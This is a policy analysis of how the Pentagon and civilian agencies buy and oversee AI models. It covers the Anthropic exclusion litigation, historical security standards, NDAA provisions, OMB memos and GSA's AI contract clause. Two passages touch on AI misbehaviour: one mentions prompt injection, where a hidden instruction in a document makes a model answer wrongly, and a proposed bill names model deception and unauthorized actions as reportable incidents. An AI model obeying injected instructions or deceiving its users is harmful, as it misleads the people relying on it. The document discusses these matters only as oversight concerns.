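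Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The measures did not cripple the company, although it may still have lost billions that it would otherwise have earned. The growth is a poor test of Anthropic's forecast, because Lin's injunction suspended the broadest measures after less than a month. Lin gave little weight to the company's later growth for that reason. The growth is better evidence about the narrower FASCSA exclusion, which no court suspended. In April the D.C. Circuit described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which fits what has happened so far better than Anthropic's forecast does.

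The exclusion may affect more companies than it legally covers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for its own payroll might drop it, because proving that the payroll software is never used for military work could cost more than buying another model. This gives the department some leverage over a developer's commercial sales, which are far larger than its sales to the Pentagon.

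### What did the pressure achieve?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the pressure. Its concessions in the fall of 2025 came before the ultimatum. Michael's March 4 email shows he still thought a deal was close, but the two sides didn't reach one.

Competitors signed, OpenAI within hours of Hegseth's announcement and others by May. The threat against Anthropic may have encouraged them, but they might well have signed anyway. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, most of them needed no pressure. The threat didn't stop OpenAI from bargaining, since it got some limits of its own and then, after the designation, stronger wording on surveillance.

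The government also made the threat less convincing by continuing to work with Anthropic. In April White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Suppliers may conclude that the government will return to them if their models are good enough.

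Pressure also works only if the supplier can end it by giving in. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the measures by accepting the terms. If she was right, a future supplier has less reason to comply, because accepting the terms may not protect it.

### Could these powers secure safety testing?

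Anthropic's refusal doesn't mean that a developer would also refuse to have its model tested. Anthropic said its restrictions were part of "the very purpose" for which its founders started the company, while testing a model on military tasks would mainly cost the developer money. Suppose a test costs $1 million and refusing it carries a 1 percent chance of exclusion. If exclusion would cost the developer $150 million in revenue, about what Anthropic linked to defense contracts for a year, the expected loss from refusing is $1.5 million, so even a 1 percent chance should be enough to make the developer agree.

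It is harder for a buyer to compel careful work. A developer under threat can still satisfy a vague testing clause by running easy tests, and excluding a bad model would remove it from the department's systems without improving it.

The exclusion laws are also an awkward basis for demanding tests. Lin reads them as covering sabotage but not carelessness, so refusing a test wouldn't count. The D.C. Circuit majority's reading might cover more, but the department would have to argue that an untested model or a withheld report amounts to manipulating a system. Both laws require the department to find that milder measures aren't reasonably available. It would have trouble making that finding honestly if it could test the model itself or decline to install it.

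The Defense Production Act has been used more directly for safety testing than either exclusion law. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, though the models didn't have to pass any test. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar reporting requirement could still help the department choose better tests of its own, because it would know where a model had failed.

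Control of network access is the power that best fits a supplier that refuses. The California case contains the clearest public description of how the department has used it. Before a new Claude model goes into operation, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. This account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The company had an interest in making the checks look thorough, but the government didn't dispute the account and relied on it in its own argument.

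So the department tested at least one supplier's models before using them. The ruling doesn't specify how many errors the department would tolerate, whether it has ever rejected a model, or whether it tests other suppliers' models the same way. But an official who can keep a model out can require a passing score without calling the supplier an adversary. The developer can then fix the fault and try again, which is much harder after a public designation.

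This power is limited by the department's willingness to wait. In February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model in use on its classified networks, turning down a new version would have left staff with an older one. The department can wait more easily now that it has several suppliers, but Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models gives officials a reason to approve a model before testers have finished.

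### Control over suppliers and the risk of silence

The department argues that a military can't let a supplier decide which lawful operations its technology may support. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He also said that, in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. In the department's view, an officer under fire can't wait for the company to answer the phone. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Joel Thayer, who wrote the statement, had also filed a brief for the government.

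This is a good argument for settling the rules before an operation starts and for refusing to buy from a company that won't settle them, but a weaker one for excluding the company. The department would have needed the phone call only if it wanted to do something the contract prohibited. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and he had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department replied in California that not buying Claude wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned this problem and that ordinary debarment rules already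 restrict subcontracting.

Critics worry most about what other developers will learn from the case. Amodei had defended the two restrictions partly on grounds of reliability, telling the department that they came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A developer that finds a similar weakness can write a limit into the contract, mention the weakness in a briefing or keep quiet. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the first option could get the developer excluded. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about how the technology could go catastrophically wrong.

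There is little direct evidence yet that developers have become quieter. The warnings come mostly from people and companies with an interest in the result, and OpenAI published limits the day after Anthropic's designation. But most of those limits repeat rules the department already had to follow. A harder test would be whether a developer responds to bad results in its own tests by asking for a limit the law doesn't require.

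The department could make that request safer without giving up control. An agreement could require the developer to list the uses for which its model has failed a test or has not been tested. In return, the department would promise not to treat the list as grounds for exclusion. A commander who wanted to use the model for something on the list would need a senior official to approve the risk in writing.

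## Can the Pentagon make technology suppliers meet security and safety standards?

The Defense Department has set technical standards for commercial suppliers since the 1980s. The long records of two of those efforts, both in computer security, offer more evidence of what the department can demand than one year of contracts with four AI companies. Suppliers mostly met the standards when the department could verify compliance and refused to buy without it, but reaching that point took years. In December 2025 Congress ordered similar standards for AI. A year later, the department does not appear to have published a contract clause that puts them into effect.

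### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the department's Computer Security Center, based at the NSA, published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for judging how well a computer system protects secrets. People called it the Orange Book because of its cover. The military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, but few commercial systems could reliably keep each user's files separate.

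The criteria had seven classes, each building on the one below.

| Class | What the system had to do |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; this class was for systems that failed to reach a higher one |
| C1 | Let users control who can read their files |
| C2 | Identify each user individually and log security-related actions |
| B1 | Label data by sensitivity and keep users from reading anything above their clearance |
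| B2 | Follow a formal model of the security rules, with a search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | Keep the part that enforces security small enough to analyze thoroughly |
| A1 | Do what B3 requires, with mathematical verification of the design |

A company that wanted a rating applied to the center. Government evaluators studied the design and documentation, tested the product and looked for flaws. If a review board agreed with their findings, the center put the product on its Evaluated Products List. The center didn't charge for the evaluation, but the company had to pay for its own engineering and a lot of paperwork.

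An evaluation commonly took two years or more, and vendors released new versions faster than that. Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in August 1996 and got its C2 rating in late 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. An earlier version, NT 3.5, had earned C2 only for use on a stand-alone computer, so an office that connected it to a network was using a setup that nobody had evaluated.

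In 1989 the center began letting vendors' own trained staff keep a rating current when a product changed, at least in the lower classes. This saved time because engineers could usually tell which parts of a program an update affected. The same approach would be harder with an AI model, because retraining it for one purpose can change its answers to unrelated questions.

Over about 15 years, several dozen products earned a rating, most at C2 or B1 and only a handful at B3 or A1. Much of the difference came from demand. A 1987 national policy, summed up in the slogan "C2 by '92," gave vendors a target date by requiring C2 protection by 1992 on many federal computers that held classified or sensitive information. Individual logins and audit logs became ordinary features of commercial operating systems.

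Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a system meant to reach A1, the top rating. It canceled the project in 1990, when test copies were already running, because it expected too few sales, and export controls would have limited them further. The Pentagon, which had written the standard, didn't buy enough A1 systems to make one worth selling.

Even the pressure to meet C2 was uneven. Offices often accepted products that vendors said met C2 before the center had finished evaluating them, partly because the rated versions were already out of date. In the late 1990s the United States moved to an international scheme, the Common Criteria, in which vendors pay private laboratories to evaluate their products.

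### From self-attestation to inspection

The second effort dealt with suppliers' networks, from which foreign hackers had been stealing weapon designs. In November 2013 the department added clause 252.204-7012 to the DFARS, its supplement to the federal procurement rules. After a revision in 2015, the clause required contractors that held sensitive unclassified defense information to meet the security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171 by the end of 2017. They also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The clause did not apply to purchases consisting only of commercial off-the-shelf products.

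The list has 110 requirements, and many are easy to check. For example, a company must use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and an inspector can quickly find out whether it does. But for years hardly anyone inspected, and a company attested to its compliance just by signing the contract.

In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it had examined did not consistently apply the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and some had not fixed known weaknesses. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking compliance.

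From November 2020, companies had to file a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is -203. Most companies still scored themselves. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87 percent had scores below 70, although the survey's sponsor, CyberSheath, sells compliance services and benefits when scores look low.

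The contractor MORSECORP filed a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was -142, but the company didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that deceive it.

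The department's main remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which for most companies with sensitive information adds an outside inspection to the same 110 requirements. Officials announced five levels in January 2020, cut them to three in November 2021 and finished the contract rule in September 2025. The rule phases in the program:

- **November 10, 2025:** new contracts begin to require self-assessments, which a company official must affirm.
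- **November 10, 2026:** companies with more sensitive information begin to need certification by an outside assessor.
- **November 10, 2027:** government assessors begin to certify companies at the highest level.
- **November 10, 2028:** the requirements apply to all relevant contracts.

The department estimated that an outside certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because companies should already have met them. The department projected in 2024 that more than 76,000 companies would need this certification, but only a few hundred had it when the first phase began. The process took 13 years from the first clause to the date for mandatory outside inspections.

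### What made suppliers comply?

The security requirements hardly changed between 2017 and 2025, but companies' incentives to meet them did. A company that could win contracts with a generous score had little reason to pay for an accurate one. Under CMMC, a company without the right certificate can lose the contract to a competitor that has one. The Orange Book had independent evaluators from the start, but buyers could often purchase products without a finished evaluation, whereas the DFARS clause was mandatory but for years nobody routinely checked whether companies met it.

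CMMC also has a fairly narrow waiver. A senior acquisition official can drop the certification requirement from a particular purchase, but the contractor must still meet the underlying security rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can grant broader waivers.

The Orange Book is probably the best precedent for AI developers. Many of the companies that need CMMC certificates are machine shops and engineering firms that depend on defense orders. OpenAI and Google are more like the computer makers of the 1990s, which would add C2 logging to a product they could sell to everyone but had little reason to build an A1 system for one customer. The Pentagon should therefore find it easier to impose a standard that banks and hospitals also value, such as protection against data theft, than one that only the military needs.

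### What Congress ordered for AI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy. The AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act took shape in July 2025, the month of the last three awards. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 26 to 1 and the House committee approved its version 55 to 2, according to Mintz's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees’ Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The House committee told the Pentagon to brief it by January 1, 2026, on the scope and objectives of the four awards. The act became law on December 18, 2025.

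*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the secretary to develop a security framework that protects a model's weights, source code and training data from threats such as theft, tampering, data poisoning and disloyal insiders. The strictest rules, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow the framework.

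Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes Congress as following a "familiar playbook", and the law directs the department to build on CMMC where feasible. Unlike the older clause, Section 1513 has no exemption for off-the-shelf products. It also covers companies with "a contract or other agreement", which should include OTAs like the four from 2025. But amending the DFARS would not automatically change an OTA, so the department would need to add the new terms to those agreements separately.

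The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Another part of the act limits the defense-specific clauses that the department can impose on commercial suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Anyone drafting an AI clause will therefore have to justify requirements that go beyond ordinary commercial practice.

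Section 1533 comes closer to reliability. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team led by CDAO must write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how models were built, and compliance with ethical principles. The department must then use it to assess all its "major" AI systems. The section doesn't directly require developers to do anything, although the department could hardly document a model's development without the developer's help.

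Congress did not set a minimum level of performance. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, find this understandable, because a standard written into a statute can go out of date quickly and is hard to change. They are more critical of the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but the definition would leave out a model that helps 40 planners choose targets, however serious its mistakes.

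Two other sections of the act relate to testing. Section 1061 requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons in unclassified form. Section 6603 directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, as Lawfare notes.

### Have contract clauses followed?

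| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 |
| 1512 | Issue a department-wide policy on AI security | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on the supplier security framework | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on AI security | August 31, 2026 |
| 1533 | Name lead offices for different uses of AI | January 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the standard assessment method | June 1, 2027 |
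| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |
| 1513 | Finish the framework and bind suppliers to it | None |

The first four deadlines have passed. The department does not appear to have published evidence that it met them, but it may have reported privately, since the updates and reports go to congressional committees. The August report was to cover current security practices, gaps and any extra legal powers the department needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The act also required a committee of senior officials to be set up by April 1, 2026, to prepare for more advanced AI. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed.

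The most important task for suppliers, writing the framework into contracts, has no deadline. Until the department does this, section 1513 gives it no claim against a company with weak security. A new DFARS clause normally goes through a public proposal and comment period. The CMMC contract rule took about 15 months from its proposal in August 2024 to its effective date. At the same pace, an AI clause proposed in January 2027 would take effect around April 2028.

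Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to design secure products. The history of C2 supports this, but vendors in the 1980s had a published standard to build to, while AI developers can't yet know what the department will require.

Section 1533 has the same timing problem as the Orange Book evaluations. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, also gave the department 120 days to update its procurement processes so that it can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. That deadline, October 3, falls eight months before the assessment method is due. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how, or whether, officials will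 coordinate the two efforts.

### The fiscal 2027 act

The next NDAA still appeared unfinished in early December 2026. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier because they objected to the war in Iran. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill, which made agreement with the Senate harder.

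In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a draft spending bill, still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

That draft has more AI provisions aimed at suppliers than the 2026 act. The section titles in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) include insider-threat reporting by large AI contractors, biosecurity requirements for buying certain models, security standards for AI agents and an AI "bill of materials", presumably a list of a system's components. Another section, on "derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs", may concern whether users can trace an answer to its sources, which would help them catch invented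 facts. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand shows what the insider-threat section might require, since the two have similar titles. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress regulates the whole industry. Large AI contractors would have to:

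- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that they are material;
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the department is still accurate and complete.

The bill covers companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions. Each of the four 2025 agreements would be large enough if a deal's worth is its ceiling, but none would be if only obligated money counts.

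Congress can put pressure on officials as well as suppliers. The Senate draft would restrict travel for some officials until they meet specified objectives, according to War on the Rocks. Two of its sections would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post held by Emil Michael. The section titles don't mention AI, but Congress could limit travel money in the same way over a late AI security framework.

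### Theft, tampering and wrong answers

The precedents are much stronger for protecting a model than for making it reliable. Under both the Orange Book and CMMC, assessors mainly check whether a protection exists and works as described. If a company keeps its model weights on a server that only 20 people can reach, the protection is the same whether the model plans fuel deliveries or drafts speeches. A skilled thief might still get in, but two assessors examining the server should reach roughly the same conclusion.

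A model's reliability depends on the task. A hypothetical model might process 99 percent of Army maintenance forms correctly but only 85 percent of Navy ones, because it misreads the Navy's abbreviations. A single pass mark would hide the difference. There is also no list of 110 steps that a company can complete to make a model accurate.

Some faults belong to both groups. For example, an enemy can hide an instruction in a document that causes the model to give a wrong answer. Testers can measure how often such attacks succeed, so the department could set a maximum success rate under section 1513, which covers tampering by adversaries, without waiting for the assessment method in section 1533. That limit would not cover errors that occur without an attack.

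Gillibrand tried to cover both in a broader bill she introduced in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines reportable incidents to include the theft of weights and "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorized actions. Before the military used AI to support lethal targeting, for example, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it realistically and documented its known failure modes. The department would also send Congress a summary of the tests. The bill doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the official would still decide whether the AI was reliable enough.

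Officials could make that decision more consistent by using classes like the Orange Book's. Section 1533 already requires CDAO's team to set assessment levels according to the risk of each use. A model could qualify for searching documents after a simple test but need a much harder one before it advised on targets. This would work only if officials barred models from uses for which they had not qualified. Congress also told the team to develop a process for approving uses, which could give the team the power to enforce that rule.

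## Can the Pentagon demand more than civilian agencies?

Civilian agencies have had a standard AI clause since October 19, 2026, while the Defense Department is still working out terms for its suppliers. The clause lets agencies test a supplier's model themselves and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon has stronger powers, especially on classified networks, where it can keep out a new version of a model. But the known terms of its agreements give it fewer written rights to test models or be told about changes to them than civilian agencies can get from the standard clause.

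### The civilian rules

Most of the civilian rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. Its director, Russell Vought, signed two memoranda on April 3, 2025, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it.

The use memo is Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Deciding who gets federal benefits is a typical case. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. The agency must then keep monitoring the AI and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026,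 to document these steps or stop using the AI.

An agency often can't see inside a commercial model. In that case it must test the model from the outside, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it.

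The purchasing memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to test the products companies offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must then let the agency keep evaluating the AI, and suppliers must provide enough access and time. For its own evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined itself, which the supplier should not be able to see. This prevents the problem with the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, under which developers could receive the benchmark datasets and train on them.

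The memo is less strict about failed tests, and only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard or that the supplier restore the old version if it doesn't. It sets no maximum error rate.

A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), followed on December 11, 2025. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke" AI and requires contracts for large language models to address truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They should make these requirements a condition of payment so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding model weights. The memo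 expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) criticized the December memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because developers choose what to include in the summaries they write, as they do in the Pentagon's performance briefings. The purchasing memo partly makes up for this by giving agencies a right to run their own tests.

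All three memos are orders to agencies, as the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles were orders to its own staff. But OMB also told agencies which subjects their contracts must cover, and an internal rule binds a supplier through those contracts.

### Where does the exemption begin?

None of the three memos covers national security systems, although the December memo encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The memos otherwise apply to the Defense Department as they do to civilian agencies.

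The legal definition of a national security system, in 44 U.S.C. § 3552, includes systems that are classified or critical to military or intelligence missions. It leaves out routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems, unless they qualify for another reason, such as being classified. An Army payroll office that buys a chatbot should normally follow the same rules as the payroll office at the Department of Labor. The purchasing memo doesn't apply to intelligence agencies at all, so the NSA is exempt even when it buys office software.

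It is unclear whether GenAI.mil is an ordinary system or a national security system. People use it largely for routine drafting, but its security grade, Impact Level 5, also covers unclassified national security systems. If it counts as an ordinary system, the Pentagon has the same duties as a civilian agency for its most widely used AI tool.

The purchasing memo did not cover the 2025 awards in any case, because it applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025. It also applies to later extensions of older contracts, but it is unclear whether an OTA counts as a contract under the memo. The 2026 agreements for classified networks are exempt.

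OMB's reason for the exemption is that other policies govern these systems. The use memo refers agencies to the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Classified work needs some different rules, since an agency can't publish a list of its secret projects. But that doesn't explain an exemption from testing with hidden data, which an agency can do in secret.

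### GSA's low prices

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole government through its OneGov program. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude for $1 per user, and it later extended the deal to October 31, 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). OpenAI, Google and xAI made similar offers in August and September 2025, at a dollar or less per agency.

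A customer that pays $1 can't put much pressure on a supplier by withholding payment. But the companies presumably offered such prices to get federal workers used to their products, and GSA could have asked for something in return. The best time to ask was before the workers depended on the products, because by the time a cheap deal runs out, switching to another model means retraining staff and rebuilding software.

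GSA tested Grok 4 in the summer of 2025, but it isn't clear whether all the suppliers' models went through the same test, or what result would have excluded a model.

GSA kept its deal with Anthropic after the Pentagon excluded the company, and expanded it on October 27, 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies now get 40 percent off charges based on how much text Claude processes, with no minimum purchase. So one part of the government treats Anthropic as a security risk while another offers its model at a discount. The lack of a minimum helps the buyer because an agency that is unhappy with Claude can stop using it.

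### How GSA's clause changed

The clause that took effect in October began as a draft that GSA circulated in March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft included a license to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. These terms were close to what the Pentagon wanted, but GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain their models, so refusals that a developer had trained into a model could stay. The wording about "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon proposed to OpenAI had no such limit, as far as the released text shows.

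Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on June 17, with comments open until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but asked for more cuts (PSC (2026)). Companies also won protection for trade secrets, a cap on some of their costs and a chance to fix a violation before GSA ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

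Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the "unbiased AI principles" in GSA's revised clause and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA removed most of the wording about unbiased principles from the final version, which requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty.

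GSA kept much more of the draft's terms on testing. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final text lets the government run automated tests for truthfulness, safety, bias and anything else it chooses. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model notably less truthful, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. GSA also strengthened the term on suspension. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with its faults, and the final clause lets it suspend the model at any time.

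The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting down the system only up to 25 percent of the order.

The Pentagon can learn most from which terms the suppliers fought over. They got GSA to change the terms on licensing, liability and ideology, but the requirements for buyer-run tests and notice of harmful changes remained. If suppliers can accept those requirements from customers that were paying a dollar, the Pentagon could probably have got them in 2025. This evidence is still weak, because the clause is less than two months old and there is hardly any record of how suppliers will carry it out. Will (2026) reported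 in *‘Hallelujah’* that even people who welcomed the clause worry about how it will work in practice.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an official departure from its own purchasing regulation. It is policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, which will go through another round of public comment and give suppliers another chance to weaken it.

### The terms side by side

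In the table, "duty" means a rule in force binds the agency. "Clause" means GSA's standard wording, which binds a supplier once it is in the contract. "Negotiated" terms depend on the deal, and "proposed" or "planned" terms are not in force. The last column covers only national security systems, because the civilian duties apply to the Pentagon's other systems.

| Term | Civilian agencies | Defense Department, national security systems |
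|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Duty: test offers where practicable; test high-impact AI before using it | Duty: a general requirement to test, under methods that may stay secret |
| Documentation | Duty: ask for a usage policy, a model summary and user guidance | Negotiated: briefings on model performance |
| Notice of changes | Clause: notice of harmful changes within seven days | Duty: ensure that suppliers make no material change without government approval; contract wording unknown |
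| Data protection | Duty: contracts ban training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent | Duty: existing security rules; planned: a security framework for AI suppliers |
| Usage rights | Proposed: any lawful purpose, in the March draft; GSA later narrowed the license | Negotiated: a lawful-use clause, with some limits for OpenAI |
| Remedies | Clause: suspend use at any time; duty: prepare to end a contract if the supplier won't correct a violation | Legal powers to exclude a supplier or keep its model off a network; contract remedies unknown |
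| Public disclosure | Duty: publish a list of AI uses and summaries of waivers | No duty to publish a list; the government released some contract text after a lawsuit, with heavy redactions |

The Pentagon's clearest advantage over civilian agencies is the right to approve changes, which comes from Trump's memorandum NSPM-11. Approval is much better than notice, which may reach a civilian agency only after a harmful change has happened. But nothing public shows that the Pentagon's agreements include this right.

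The civilian requirements may be weaker in practice than they are on paper. An office in a hurry can decide that testing is not practicable. Agencies also often buy AI through resellers, and when they do, what they can learn depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate, according to the December memo.

### What each buyer has to bargain with

The Defense Department accounts for almost 99 percent of what federal agencies might eventually pay under current AI contracts, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all the civilian agencies together. But the gap matters little to developers such as OpenAI and Google, which don't depend on either customer.

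The Pentagon can also negotiate more freely, because an OTA lets it write nearly every term from scratch. A few civilian agencies, including NASA, have similar authority, but most buy under standard rules. This freedom helps most when the buyer knows what to ask for. An inexperienced official writing an OTA can forget to include a testing right, which a GSA clause provides without negotiation.

Technical skill is spread more evenly between the Pentagon and civilian agencies than their budgets are. The Pentagon has the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the NSA, but it cut its operational testing office by about half. CAISI, the government center that evaluates models before release, is part of the civilian Commerce Department. A small agency with no AI specialists could not match the Pentagon or CAISI, but it could use their results.

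Classified test data are an advantage for military tasks. A developer can't have trained its model on secret reports that never left a government network, so such training can't have inflated the score. But test data only need to be unseen by the developer, not classified, and civilian agencies have private data of their own. The tax authorities have returns and the Department of Veterans Affairs has medical files, and either could be used for a hidden test once the agency had dealt with privacy.

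The Pentagon has more power to exclude a supplier because only it can use one of the two exclusion laws. Using that power has also narrowed its choice of suppliers. A civilian agency dissatisfied with ChatGPT can turn to Claude, Gemini or Grok, but the Pentagon has ruled out Claude for itself.

Whether a buyer can wait depends more on the task than on the department. A benefits office can have its staff read letters themselves for another month. A military personnel office can also wait, but intelligence analysts in the middle of a war may not have that option. Civilian and defense buyers are both under orders to hurry. The use memo tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further by setting a 30-day target for getting new models to users.

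### A model update that makes more mistakes

Suppose two offices use the same developer's model to pull dates out of documents. One is a civilian benefits office that reads 1,000 letters a day. The other is an intelligence office that reads 1,000 reports a day on a classified network. The developer then releases a new version that is better at programming but worse at dates, and the error rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. Each office would get 20 more wrong dates a day. (All these figures are invented.)

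The benefits office has the GSA clause in its contract. If the developer notices the problem on the day of the change and takes the full seven days to report it, the office will have made about 140 extra errors. But the developer may not notice, because its tests probably don't include benefits letters, and the office would then depend on its own checks. The purchasing memo gives quarterly or twice-yearly evaluations as examples, and the office would make about 1,800 extra errors in 90 days.

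Testing the new version before the old one disappears would be much better. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer both versions side by side for 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one. According to the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026), the final clause still combines notice with access to the next model and tests by the buyer.

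With that access, the office could run both versions on letters whose dates it already knows. On 200 letters, it should expect about two errors from the old version and six from the new one. If the errors are independent, the new version has about a one in ten chance of looking no worse than the old one. On 1,000 letters, the office should expect about 10 and 30 errors, and the chance of being misled falls below one in 1,000. Preparing the 1,000 correct answers is most of the work, but the office can reuse them to test later versions if the developer never sees them.

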